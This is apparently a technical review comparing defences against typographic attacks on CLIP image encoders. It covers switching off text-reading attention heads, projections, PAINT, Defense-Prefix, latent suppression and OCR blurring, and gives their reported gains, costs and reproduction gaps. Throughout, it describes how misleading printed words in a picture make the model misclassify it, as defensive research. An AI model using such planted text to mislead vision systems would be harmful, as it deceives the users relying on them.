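Switching the heads off changes later computations, although Hufe and colleagues describe their change as leaving all other computations intact. They edit only the class token, but later layers compute their outputs from the edited token, and the patches' states change because patches can attend to it. The experiments therefore measure the total effect of switching the heads off, including any compensation by later layers, not just the direct effect.

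The results below come from switching the selected heads off on every image. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large.

### Turning attention to the patches up and down

Redirection can also be varied by degree. Hufe and colleagues set α to eleven values from 0 to 1 in all the heads of a circuit and measured the probabilities of the object's label and the printed label on ImageNet-100 images with added words. The attacks became less effective as α increased.

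α is the class token's share in the formula, so a higher α must reduce attention to the patches. The main text is consistent with this, but one figure caption in the paper has it backwards, with a higher α raising attention to the patches and a lower α making the model more robust.

The improvement at high α partly reflects how the team chose the heads, since they added a head to the circuit only if removing it raised accuracy on this kind of image. The result at low α is more informative. There the heads attend more to the patches and the printed label becomes more likely, an effect the team did not test for when choosing the heads. This is good evidence that these heads carry the word to the class token.

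Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five values of α on five models. Across the models, accuracy at identifying the object rose steadily with α and was highest at α = 1, while accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images hardly changed. The stable clean accuracy suggests that the heads carry little general information about the picture.

### Choosing the heads one at a time

A high attention score is not enough for a head to enter the Dyslexify circuit. Hufe and colleagues build the circuit step by step:

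1. Start with an empty circuit and a skip counter at zero.
2. Take the next head in the ranking. Switch it off together with the heads already in the circuit, and measure accuracy on clean and attacked images.
3. If attacked accuracy is no higher than with the current circuit, skip the head and add 1 to the counter. Stop if the counter has reached 10. Otherwise go back to step 2.
4. If clean accuracy is now 1 point or more below that of the intact model, stop without adding the head.
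5. Otherwise add the head, set the counter back to zero and go back to step 2.

In this invented run, the intact model scores 80.0% on clean images and 50.0% on attacked ones.

| Head tried | Clean | Attacked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.9% | 56.0% | Add: gain of 6.0, total clean loss of 0.1 |
| B | 79.9% | 55.8% | Skip: attacked accuracy fell by 0.2 |
| C | 79.6% | 61.0% | Add: gain of 5.0, total clean loss of 0.4 |
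| D | 79.4% | 61.5% | Add: gain of 0.5, total clean loss of 0.6 |
| E | 78.8% | 66.0% | Stop: total clean loss of 1.2 |

The circuit is A, C and D. The algorithm measures clean loss relative to the intact model, so the heads' combined loss is limited to 1 point, but it measures each head's gain relative to the current circuit. The search stops at head E, even though adding E would have gained 4.5 points, and the algorithm never tests the heads after it, some of which might have helped without increasing the clean loss.

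A greedy search can also miss heads that carry redundant information. If heads B and D carry the same word, the algorithm may skip B because D is still active, and it doesn't return to B after switching D off.

The search needs no gradients, since every step only runs the model forward. It does need labelled images to compute both accuracies, and Hufe and colleagues used the training images of ImageNet-100, with and without printed words. They describe the method as training-free in the conference abstract and, more exactly, as "gradient-free" in the full paper. No weights change, but the labelled images determine which heads the algorithm removes. Selecting heads by the Clarity Score needs no labels.

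### How many heads the circuits contain

| Model | Heads selected | Published total | Published share | Share with 16 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 144 | 5.6% | – |
| ViT-L | 29 | 288 | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 384 | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 480 | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 576 | 4.5% | 3.4% |

The published totals equal 12 heads per layer for every model. That is right for ViT-B, but the larger models have 16. Liu and colleagues, for instance, show examples from a head numbered 13 in ViT-L. The last column gives the corrected shares. The error may affect only the published totals, but if the search also covered only 12 heads per layer, it missed a quarter of the candidates in the four larger models.

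The four larger circuits are similar in size, although ViT-bigG has twice as many heads in total as ViT-L. Circuit size depends on the stopping rules as well as the model, and allowing a greater loss of accuracy on clean images could add more heads. The ViT-H circuit has 24 heads, while the random-direction method from the July 2026 paper selects 15 for that model by default.

### Gains on photographs of real notes

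The table shows the change in attacked accuracy, in percentage points, on the three sets of photographs. "Random directions" is the July 2026 method. The last two columns show results for the selections Liu and colleagues made with the Clarity Score and with text attribution, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Set and model | Dyslexify | Random directions | Clarity | Text attribution |
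|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, ViT-B | 12.0 | 12.4 | 9.7 (7.5 to 11.9) | 12.3 (10.0 to 14.6) |
| RTA-100, ViT-L | 16.6 | 14.3 | 11.6 (9.3 to 14.0) | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) |
| RTA-100, ViT-H | 15.2 | 22.8 | 21.8 (19.0 to 24.6) | 22.2 (19.4 to 25.0) |
| RTA-100, ViT-g | 12.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 (14.5 to 19.5) | 15.7 (13.3 to 18.2) |
| RTA-100, ViT-bigG | 11.9 | 14.7 | 13.8 (11.2 to 16.5) | 14.8 (12.5 to 17.2) |
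| Disentangling, ViT-B | 31.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 (32.5 to 47.5) | 40.6 (33.1 to 48.1) |
| Disentangling, ViT-L | 10.0 | 16.6 | 23.8 (16.9 to 30.6) | 18.1 (11.9 to 24.4) |
| Disentangling, ViT-H | 26.7 | 36.1 | 46.9 (39.4 to 54.4) | 40.0 (31.9 to 48.1) |
| Disentangling, ViT-g | 9.4 | 23.4 | 32.5 (25.6 to 40.0) | 27.5 (20.6 to 34.4) |
| Disentangling, ViT-bigG | 20.0 | 24.5 | 40.6 (33.1 to 48.1) | 24.4 (18.1 to 31.2) |
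| PAINT, ViT-B | 14.5 | 13.6 | 8.2 (0.9 to 15.5) | 11.8 (3.6 to 20.0) |
| PAINT, ViT-L | 14.5 | 7.7 | 6.4 (−2.7 to 15.5) | 4.5 (−4.5 to 13.6) |
| PAINT, ViT-H | 21.8 | 26.2 | 25.5 (16.4 to 34.5) | 27.3 (18.2 to 36.4) |
| PAINT, ViT-g | 16.4 | 22.3 | 18.2 (9.1 to 27.3) | 19.1 (10.0 to 28.2) |
| PAINT, ViT-bigG | 21.8 | 30.1 | 20.9 (11.8 to 30.0) | 20.0 (12.7 to 28.2) |

Attacked accuracy rose in every comparison. To get the intervals, Liu and colleagues resampled the test photos 10,000 times, each time recomputing the difference between the edited and intact models on the same photos. Only the two intervals for ViT-L on PAINT include zero, so there is little doubt that switching off the selected heads improves attacked accuracy.

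It is less clear which method chooses the best heads. The three newer selections do better than Dyslexify on ViT-H and ViT-g, but Dyslexify has the largest gain for ViT-L on both RTA-100 and PAINT. On PAINT, the intervals are so wide that most of the differences between columns could be due to chance.

The Disentangling gains are not quite comparable either, because the papers seem to have used different numbers of photos. The percentages from Liu and colleagues are consistent with 160 photos, and those for the other two methods with 180. Each intact model gets 19 or 20 more photos right in the larger set, so the 20 extra photos are probably pictures of the 20 objects without a misleading word. The intact models already get nearly all of these right, so including them makes the gain look smaller. The largest gain that Liu and colleagues report, 46.9 points, amounts to 75 photos. Over 180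 photos, that would be 41.7 points, still well above the 26.7 for Dyslexify.

### Gains on images with added words

Dyslexify raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with printed words by 16.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model. Printed words lowered the accuracy of the intact ViT-H from 83.7% on clean images to 54.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 75.3%, recovering 72% of the loss. It recovered 60% for ViT-g and between 72% and 73% for the other three models. This is an easy test because the images have the same classes and fonts as the ones used to choose the heads. However, switching off the same heads also raised accuracy on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, by 20.2 to 28.7 points.

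The two later papers, written by the same six researchers, use a more varied set of 5,000 ImageNet-100 pictures. An image-editing model added a wrong class name to each picture in one of seven styles, including neon signs, speech balloons, engraved plates and watermarks. The random-direction method gained 16.7 to 22.5 points on these images. Liu and colleagues reported gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points with the Clarity Score and 16.0 to 22.5 with text attribution, with intervals of little more than a point on either side. The heads therefore matter for lettering that looks different from black print or handwritten notes.

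Hufe and colleagues also tested Dyslexify on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. They chose a new circuit using images from the ISIC2019 dermatology collection and tested it on that collection and three others, with misleading diagnoses added to the images.

| Collection | Clean accuracy, intact model | Attacked, intact | Attacked, edited | Share of loss recovered |
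|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% | 70% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% | 88% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% | 55% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 31% |

The circuit worked well on the Melanoma collection but less well on BCN20k and HAM10k. In this test, ISIC2019 images are classified only as benign or malignant, while BCN20k has eight diagnoses and HAM10k has seven. A circuit chosen using two classes may not be the best one for distinguishing seven or eight. The intact model is also poor at the finer task, so even a perfect defence would leave it wrong on about two-thirds of the images.

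### Errors that remain

Accuracy on attacked images doesn't show which wrong labels the edited model chooses. The July 2026 paper also reports how often each model chose the written word, so the remaining wrong answers must be other labels.

| RTA-100 | Object | Written word | Another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, intact | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.9% |
| ViT-B/16, edited | 68.7% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
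| ViT-H/14, intact | 53.4% | 42.0% | 4.6% |
| ViT-H/14, edited | 76.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

In ViT-B/16, predictions of the written word fell by 18.2 points, but predictions of the correct object rose by only 12.4. The other 5.8 points went to labels that were neither the object nor the word. The edited model may have lost some information about the object along with the word, or the tag may hide enough of the object to make it hard to recognize.

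ViT-L/14 chose the written word for 47.8% of the Disentangling photos with the selected text heads on and 31.1% with them off, so attacks still succeeded about two-thirds as often. Some of the information must reach the image vector by another route, such as text heads in earlier layers or heads just below the threshold.

### Repeating the Dyslexify results

The group behind the two later papers reran Dyslexify for comparison and did not always get the published results. On the 180 photos in Disentangling, Liu and colleagues report a rerun accuracy of 53.9% for ViT-H, compared with the published 72.2%, a difference of 33 photos. The intact model gets about 46% right, so switching the heads off gains about 8 points in the rerun, compared with 26.7 in the published result.

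| Disentangling | Published | Rerun, July 2026 paper | Rerun, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| ViT-L | 60.6% | 68.9% | 60.6% |
| ViT-H | 72.2% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| ViT-g | 67.2% | 75.6% | 64.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 68.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 70.7% | 67.6% | 63.7% |

For ViT-L and ViT-g, the July paper's rerun accuracy is more than 8 points above the published figure, and the two reruns differ from each other by 8 and 11 points. The discrepancies are smaller on RTA-100. For ViT-H, the rerun gives 66.1% and the published figure is 68.3%.

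A small test set can't explain the 18-point gap. The two groups' reported accuracies for the intact ViT-H on Disentangling differ by only one photo, so they were evidently testing nearly the same thing. The edited models must differ, most likely because the search selected different heads.

The amount of data is one possible cause. For the rerun in the July paper, the team computed the attention scores on about 1,280 images, or 0.1% of ImageNet's training set. Hufe and colleagues used 10,000 images for the scores and the full ImageNet-100 training set for the search. They report that a much smaller random subset gives nearly the same circuits and similar gains, which counts against this explanation. However, that subset may still have contained far more than 1,280 images.

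The greedy search could also magnify small differences. A slightly different ranking may put a head whose removal lowers clean accuracy early in the order, and the search then stops before it reaches several heads that would be useful to switch off. For ViT-bigG, the rerun has a slightly higher clean accuracy than the published version (85.1% against 84.7%), as one would expect if its circuit were smaller. For ViT-H, both versions score 83.4%, which gives no sign of a smaller circuit. Comparing the lists of selected heads would show whether the search is the cause.

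The gap affects how much better the newer methods look. Averaged over the five models and the three sets of photographs, the random-direction method beats the rerun in the same paper by 6.8 points and the published Dyslexify results by 4.6. For the selections by Liu and colleagues, the fairest comparison with the published results is on RTA-100, where average accuracy is 69.9% with the Clarity Score, 70.8% with text attribution and 68.5% with Dyslexify. On PAINT, Dyslexify is slightly ahead at 72.2%, compared with 70.9% for the Clarity Score and 71.6% for text attribution. Both newer selections have a clear lead only on Disentangling, where the Clarity Score reaches 82.4% and text attribution 75.8%, compared with 70.7% for Dyslexify. The smaller set of photos doesn't explain that lead, because adding 20 easy photos would raise the newer selections' accuracy further.

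## What head removal costs, compared with other defences

Switching off text heads can make the model misclassify ordinary photos that it used to get right, and can stop it from recognizing words that its user wanted it to read. Hufe and colleagues measured both effects for Dyslexify. Liu and colleagues measured only the first and left the second to future work. Other defences change the output vector, the weights, the prompt or the picture instead.

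### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

The Dyslexify search stops before accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 training images falls by 1 point, so a small loss on that dataset's other images is expected. The change on those images ranged from a gain of 0.64 points for ViT-B to a loss of 0.66 for ViT-g. Food-101 and FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 10,000 photos of 100 aircraft variants, are better tests because the search did not use them. ViT-L had the largest losses on both. Its accuracy fell 1.17 points on Food-101 (from 90.48% to 89.31%), which means about 12% more wrong answers, and 1.74 points on Aircraft (from 36.36% to 34.62%). The other models mostly stayed within 1 point of their original accuracy.

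Liu and colleagues report an average loss of 1.0 point in clean accuracy over five models when they select heads by the Clarity Score. ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points (95% interval 2.6 to 4.0), while the other four lost between 0.3 and 0.8. The paper's abstract gives the loss as up to 1%, which fits the average but not ViT-bigG. Selecting heads by text attribution led to smaller losses, between 0.0 and 0.7 points.

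These losses are small compared with those from suppressing heads at random. For each model, the team drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the Clarity selection. Suppressing these sets lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, depending on the model, and the worst set lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 62.1 points. Selecting heads by either score evidently avoids the ones that matter most for ordinary recognition.

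### What the object test sets can miss

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. With 100 equally large classes, a class that falls from 100% to 0% lowers the average by only 1 point. The classes most at risk are the ones CLIP recognizes partly by the text on them, such as packaged food, medicine bottles and shopfronts. Two jars of the same shape may differ only in what is printed on them.

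ImageNet-100 is a poor test for such losses. When Hufe and colleagues blurred the text that a detector found in its photos, the accuracy of the intact models changed by at most 0.28 points. Text contributes little to classifying these photos, so a model that couldn't recognise written words might still score about as well.

Aircraft may be more revealing, since airliners often have the airline's name and sometimes the model number on the fuselage. Part of ViT-L's 1.74-point loss could come from no longer reading this text. The loss could also come from a reduced general ability to tell similar shapes apart. Testing the intact model on the same photos with the lettering blurred would help separate the two explanations.

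Another useful test would be to paste the correct class name onto each picture, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and measure how much of the benefit of correct words an edited encoder loses.

### Lost reading

Hufe and colleagues tested reading directly on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped pictures that each show one word. Each picture comes with a small lexicon of 50 words and a medium one of 1,000, both of which include the right answer. They used the words in each lexicon as the candidate labels for zero-shot classification and counted how often CLIP chose the right one. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time with the small lexicon and 0.1% with the medium one.

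| Model | Intact, small lexicon | After Dyslexify | Loss in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 30.5 | 55% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 30.3 | 46% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 12.2 | 19% |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% | 13.7 | 21% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 20.4 | 27% |

With the medium lexicon, the edited models scored between 11.4% (ViT-B) and 29.4% (ViT-bigG). ViT-L lost 20.5 points there and ViT-H lost 8.6.

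This is a much larger loss of accuracy than on any of the object test sets, but the edited models can still read. Even ViT-B does about 12 times better than chance with 50 words and over 100 times better with 1,000. The three largest models keep at least roughly three-quarters of their accuracy. Dyslexify still undid most of the damage printed words did to ViT-H on ImageNet-100. One plausible reason is that a cropped word has no object competing with it. A faint trace of the spelling may be enough to pick one word out of 50 but too weak to outweigh a dog that fills the rest of the photo.

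The loss of reading ability can also differ between models that gain similar protection. Dyslexify's gains on RTA-100 were similar for ViT-L and ViT-H, but ViT-L lost more than twice as much reading ability. Either ViT-L's text heads carry a larger share of the written-word information, or the search removed some heads unnecessarily.

Hufe and colleagues conclude that their edited models are unsuitable for any application that benefits from reading text. The selections by Liu and colleagues protect ViT-H better than Dyslexify does, but they may well impair its reading more. Without an IIIT5K result for those selections, it is impossible to say which method better balances protection and reading ability.

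### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

Instead of switching the selected heads off for every image, the gate that Liu and colleagues tried decides separately for each image and head. It uses a firing statistic, the length of the vector that head *i* adds to the class token:

$$\varphi_i(x) = \Big\lVert \Big(\sum_t a_t^{(i)}(x)\,v_t^{(i)}(x)\Big)^{\top} W_{(i)}^{O} \Big\rVert_2$$

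Here *a* is the class token's attention weight on position *t*, *v* is the value vector at that position, and *W*ᴼ is the head's part of the output matrix. The team computed the statistic's mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images. At test time, the gate suppresses the head if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

Suppose a head's mean is 2.0 and its standard deviation is 0.4. An image with a statistic of 2.7 is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of 1.5 would switch the head off but a threshold of 2 would not. The check adds little computation because the model already calculates nearly everything in the formula.

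The table gives average accuracy over the five models. The last column is the set of pictures with words added by an image-editing model.

| Heads suppressed | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Clarity, always | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
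| Text attribution, always | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

Gating helps most where always suppressing the heads lowers clean accuracy most. For ViT-bigG with the Clarity selection, it reduced the clean loss from 3.3 points to 0.4 and raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 1.7 points. It has less to recover with text attribution, where always suppressing the chosen heads lowers ViT-bigG's clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. With this selection, gating saved about 0.1 points of clean accuracy on average but lowered accuracy on attacked images by 0.5 to 2.8 points, so it is hardly worthwhile.

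According to the paper, the defence loses little performance on clean images because they rarely trigger the gate. The chosen thresholds make this doubtful. For text attribution, the best threshold was 0.25 in three of the five models. If the firing statistic followed a normal distribution, about 40% of clean images would exceed that threshold for any given head. About 7% would exceed a threshold of 1.5. Heads that are switched off so often on clean images must be fairly harmless to remove, even without a gate.

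The calibration images may also contain text. The method requires text-free images, but the team used half of ImageNet-100's validation set, and Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in that dataset. Such images would raise the mean and the spread, making the gate less sensitive to added words.

A gate of this kind can't restore useful reading, because the head responds to lettering in the picture whether it is an attack or a correct product name. The gate will therefore tend to switch the head off in both cases.

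### Clean scores on photographs of skin lesions

For WhyLesionCLIP, the medical model that Hufe and colleagues protected against misleading diagnoses, three of the four clean scores went up.

| Collection | Intact | After Dyslexify | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80% | 77.47% | −0.33 |
| Melanoma | 84.10% | 84.40% | +0.30 |
| BCN20k | 31.99% | 32.49% | +0.50 |
| HAM10k | 35.66% | 40.20% | +4.54 |

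The first three changes are small. The gain on HAM10k is too large to be chance if the test used all 10,015 images, but it may not mean better diagnosis. About two-thirds of the images in HAM10k show ordinary moles, so a model that answered "mole" more often could score higher even if it missed more cancers. A model that always answered "mole" would score higher than both versions in the table. Accuracy for each diagnosis, particularly the share of melanomas detected, would show whether diagnosis improved.

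Text in medical images can also be useful. The same team trained linear probes on WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for X-rays, and recovered added words from it more easily than from the skin-lesion model. They suggest that X-ray training images often contain letters, such as the "R" that marks the patient's right side. A hospital that removed the text heads from such a model would need to check whether the model could still use the marker.

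### Projecting the spelling out of the vector

The oldest of the rival defences works on CLIP's output. Materzyńska and colleagues multiply the vectors from both encoders by a learned matrix *W* that reduces 512 numbers to 256. To train it, they took ImageNet photos with their class names, printed a string on a copy of each photo, and also rendered the string alone on a white background. Half the strings were English words and half were random letters. The training objective rewards *W* for keeping a photo close to its class name and to the copy with the string, and penalizes matches based on the string itself. An extra term

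$$\gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$$

keeps the rows of *W* nearly at right angles and of equal length, so that the matrix mostly drops directions instead of distorting the ones it keeps. This term matters a great deal. Without it, accuracy on clean photos was 12.89% instead of 50.37%.

The projection removes nearly all reading that depends on the final vector. It cut the share of pictures of English words that CLIP matched to the right string, among about 20,000, from 76.27% to 1.39%. For nonsense strings, the share afterwards was 0.09%. Accuracy on ImageNet photos with printed strings rose from 33.04% to 40.62%, but accuracy on photos without them fell from 56.72% to 50.37%. The paper overstates the separation by calling it clean, since the loss of more than 6 points indicates that some of the directions that carry spelling also carry information about objects.

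### Changing the weights or the prompt

PAINT changes the image encoder's weights. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the encoder on photos with printed wrong labels, then mix it with the original:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With α at 0.35, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 2.0 to 3.0 is set to 2.35. A higher α gives more protection but moves the model further from the original pretrained one. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024), which uses PAINT as a baseline, writes the formula with α and 1 − α swapped, so a published α can be interpreted only with its formula. For ViT-L/14, PAINT raised accuracy on photos of real notes by 41 points, although the fine-tuning images did not include the classes in those photos. Larger models were easier to fool but also gained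 more from PAINT.

Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder as it is. Azuma and Matsui learn a single new word vector and insert it before every class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a", the learned prefix, and "dog". In the dog-and-pizza example, the image vector would not move at all. The prefix might instead lower the similarity to "pizza" from 0.26 to 0.22 and that to "dog" only from 0.24 to 0.23, which is enough to correct the label. (These numbers are invented.)

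To find the vector, the program minimizes two losses on pairs of clean and attacked images:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{prefix}}(\text{correct class}\mid \text{attacked image}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{plain}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{prefix}}\big)$$

The first part rewards the right answer despite the written word. The second part increases with the difference between the class probabilities for the clean image with and without the prefix. Azuma and Matsui set λ to 3.

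They compared all three defences on ViT-B/32. The table gives averages over ten ordinary datasets, the same ten with wrong labels printed on the images, and the three sets of real notes.

| Defence | Ordinary photos | Printed labels | Real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Learned projection | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

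Defense-Prefix has the best result on real notes and loses the least accuracy on ordinary photos. The projection nearly matches it on the notes but loses 12 points on ordinary photos. PAINT is clearly ahead on printed labels, which resemble its fine-tuning images, and well behind on handwriting. This comparison may understate how well PAINT works, because ViT-B/32 is a small model and PAINT does better with larger ones.

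Losses are again larger on some individual datasets than on ImageNet. PAINT lost 0.20 points on ImageNet but 3.42 on a dataset of car models, where reading the badges could help. It also lost 2.12 points on cat and dog breeds, where there are no badges to read. Performance on fine distinctions seems to fall generally, whether or not reading is involved.

The prefix also works outside classification. Azuma and Matsui inserted it into the class names of RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP, without retraining the detector. On attacked images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the detector's average precision rose by 16.0 points, and on clean images it changed by 0.1. The defence needs class names, so it can't be used in a program that compares images with images or passes the image encoder's output to a chat model.

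### Suppressing latents instead of heads

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, remove latents from the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce its own input. Theirs has 49,152 latents for the 768 numbers of the residual stream in ViT-B/32. For the defence, they used the last layer and selected every latent *j* with

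$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{with words}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{without words}}[f_j] + \tau$$

where *f*ⱼ is the latent's activation and the averages run over ImageNet-100 images with and without printed labels. They then added any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above λ with one already selected. With τ at 1 and λ at 0.2, this gave 495 latents, about 1% of the total. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

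| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The paper claims a new best result on PAINT, but the set has only 110 photos, so a one-point lead is about one photo. The prefix changes the text vectors and the suppression changes the image vector, so the two can be used together without modification. Together they did better than either alone on Disentangling, but no better than the best single defence on the other two sets.

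An advantage of working at the last layer is that no later layer can compensate. But by then, information about the written word has mixed with everything else in the vector, and one latent may represent both a written word and the thing it names. Suppressing heads acts earlier, while information about the word is still moving to the class token.

### Blurring the text before CLIP sees it

A much simpler defence removes the word from the picture. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran PaddleOCR, an existing text detector, on each image, blurred every box it found, and gave the result to the unmodified CLIP. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with wrong labels printed on them.

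| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94% | 66.84% | 68.52% | 67.86% |
| ViT-L | 51.90% | 72.22% | 75.12% | 74.30% |
| ViT-H | 54.08% | 75.34% | 79.98% | 80.00% |
| ViT-g | 46.70% | 68.76% | 79.56% | 78.48% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90% | 78.64% | 80.84% | 80.52% |

Blurring outperforms Dyslexify in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and lowers accuracy on clean images by at most 0.28 points. Adding Dyslexify to the blurring lowers accuracy in four models and makes no real difference in ViT-H. The text heads apparently do little harm once blurring has removed the word, so switching them off only reduces accuracy slightly.

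The Dyslexify paper argues that blurring adds computation for every image, while Dyslexify needs only one search per model, and that blurring explains nothing about how the model works. The first point is fair, but the paper gives no timings for the detector, so it's unclear whether the extra computation is serious. The second is a reason to study heads, but it gives someone who only wants correct labels no reason to prefer Dyslexify.

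The choice of test is a stronger reason for caution, because clear print in a common font is easy for a text detector to find. The comparison does not include the handwritten notes, where the detector might miss a word and leave the attack at full strength. Like head removal, blurring destroys useful text along with misleading text, but a program can still use the original picture for reading and the blurred one for naming objects.

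*QuISE* (2026) applies the idea of editing the picture to chat models that answer questions about images. It looks for text that influences the answer to the user's question, then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text in each with a different word unrelated to the question and the picture. It changes the original answer only if both copies lead to the same new one. Unlike blurring, this leaves text that doesn't affect the answer in place. It also works with commercial models whose weights are secret, but each question requires several runs of the model.

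### Defense-Prefix against head removal

Hufe and colleagues trained their own Defense-Prefix for ViT-L and compared it with Dyslexify.

| | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100, clean | Food-101, clean | Aircraft, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.40% | 50.56% | 61.81% | 79.76% | 90.48% | 36.36% |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.20% | 82.78% | 71.82% | 81.70% | 89.83% | 32.94% |
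| Dyslexify | 71.00% | 60.56% | 76.36% | 79.52% | 89.31% | 34.62% |

Neither Dyslexify nor the prefix is better in general for this model. Dyslexify scores higher on two of the three attack sets, but the prefix has the higher average across the three, at 72.3% versus 69.3%. When every photo counts equally, Dyslexify leads with 70.0% versus 65.9%, because RTA-100 supplies most of the photos.

The paper argues that Dyslexify carries over better to other clean datasets because it targets the mechanism of the attack. The prefix loses twice as much accuracy as Dyslexify on Aircraft but less on Food-101, so these two datasets only weakly support the argument. The prefix gains accuracy on ImageNet-100, probably because it was trained on those classes.

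Across five models, Liu and colleagues found that Defense-Prefix lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points on average and scored 63.6% on RTA-100, 6 to 7 points below their own selections. The gap grows with model size up to ViT-H. On RTA-100, text attribution leads Defense-Prefix by 3.1 points for ViT-B, 12.1 for ViT-H and 8.0 for ViT-bigG.

The mismatch in the number of Disentangling photos also affects this comparison. On PAINT, the percentages are consistent with 103 photos for Defense-Prefix and 110 for the new selections, so the comparison is not exactly matched, although the paper describes it that way. RTA-100 is the best guide to the difference because it is large and shows no such mismatch.

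### Labels, computing time and memory

The defences also have different setup requirements. The last column matters to anyone who has already computed vectors for a large image collection.

| Defence | What it changes | Data for setting it up | Stored image vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned projection | Both output vectors | Photos with class names, rendered strings | One matrix multiplication each |
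| PAINT | Image encoder's weights | Labelled photos with added words | Recompute |
| Defense-Prefix | Text input | Labelled photos, with and without added words | Keep |
| Suppressed latents | Residual stream | Photos for the autoencoder, labelled photos for tuning | Recompute |
| Dyslexify | Selected heads | Labelled photos, with and without added words | Recompute |
| Clarity selection | Selected heads | Unlabelled photos | Recompute |
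| Text attribution | Selected heads | Unlabelled photos, a few labelled attacks for the threshold | Recompute |
| Blurring | Pixels | None, given a text detector | Recompute where there is text |

Azuma and Matsui list the need to update stored vectors as a drawback of both the projection and PAINT. The projection only requires multiplying each stored vector by a matrix, which takes almost no time, whereas PAINT has to process every image again.

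Gated Clarity needs slightly more data than the table shows for the Clarity selection. The gate's calibration images need no labels, but Liu and colleagues chose its threshold by measuring accuracy on labelled attacked images, so the gated method depends on labels.

Hufe and colleagues timed Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix on one H200 graphics processor with the full ImageNet-100 training set. Dyslexify took 1.1 hours for ViT-B, 6.5 for ViT-L and 6.7 for ViT-H, while training a Defense-Prefix took 4.1, 6.4 and 11.0 hours. Searching with a smaller random subset of the images would cut most of Dyslexify's running time. Dyslexify also ran on every model they tested within 24 GB of memory. Defense-Prefix exceeded that limit on models larger than ViT-L because training the prefix requires gradients. Both methods take far longer than the random-direction method of *Towards Robustness against Typographic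 Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, which selects heads in under a minute and, according to that paper, protects better than either.

Liu and colleagues run each training image through the image encoder once and save the activations. They then train their dictionaries on these activations for 30 rounds, each using a tenth of the ImageNet training set. They give formulas for the computation required but no running times. Their formula for Dyslexify overestimates the computation because it assumes that the search tries every head in the model, when the search usually stops much earlier.

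### Choosing a defence

1. Decide whether the application needs to read. If it does, keep an intact encoder for that task. Defense-Prefix is the natural choice for classification, because it leaves the image vectors unchanged and the user can omit the prefix when searching for text.
2. If the model's weights are out of reach, edit the picture. Blurring is enough for naming objects, and *QuISE* is designed for open questions.
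3. If the weights are available and a text detector is fast enough, try blurring first. Test it on photos of handwriting before relying on it.
4. If a large collection of image vectors already exists and the class names are known, try Defense-Prefix before anything that requires recomputing them.
5. If the encoder must be robust without extra work per image, switch off text heads. For large models, start with random directions or text attribution. Use the Clarity Score if there are no labelled images at all, and add a gate only if the clean loss is too large.
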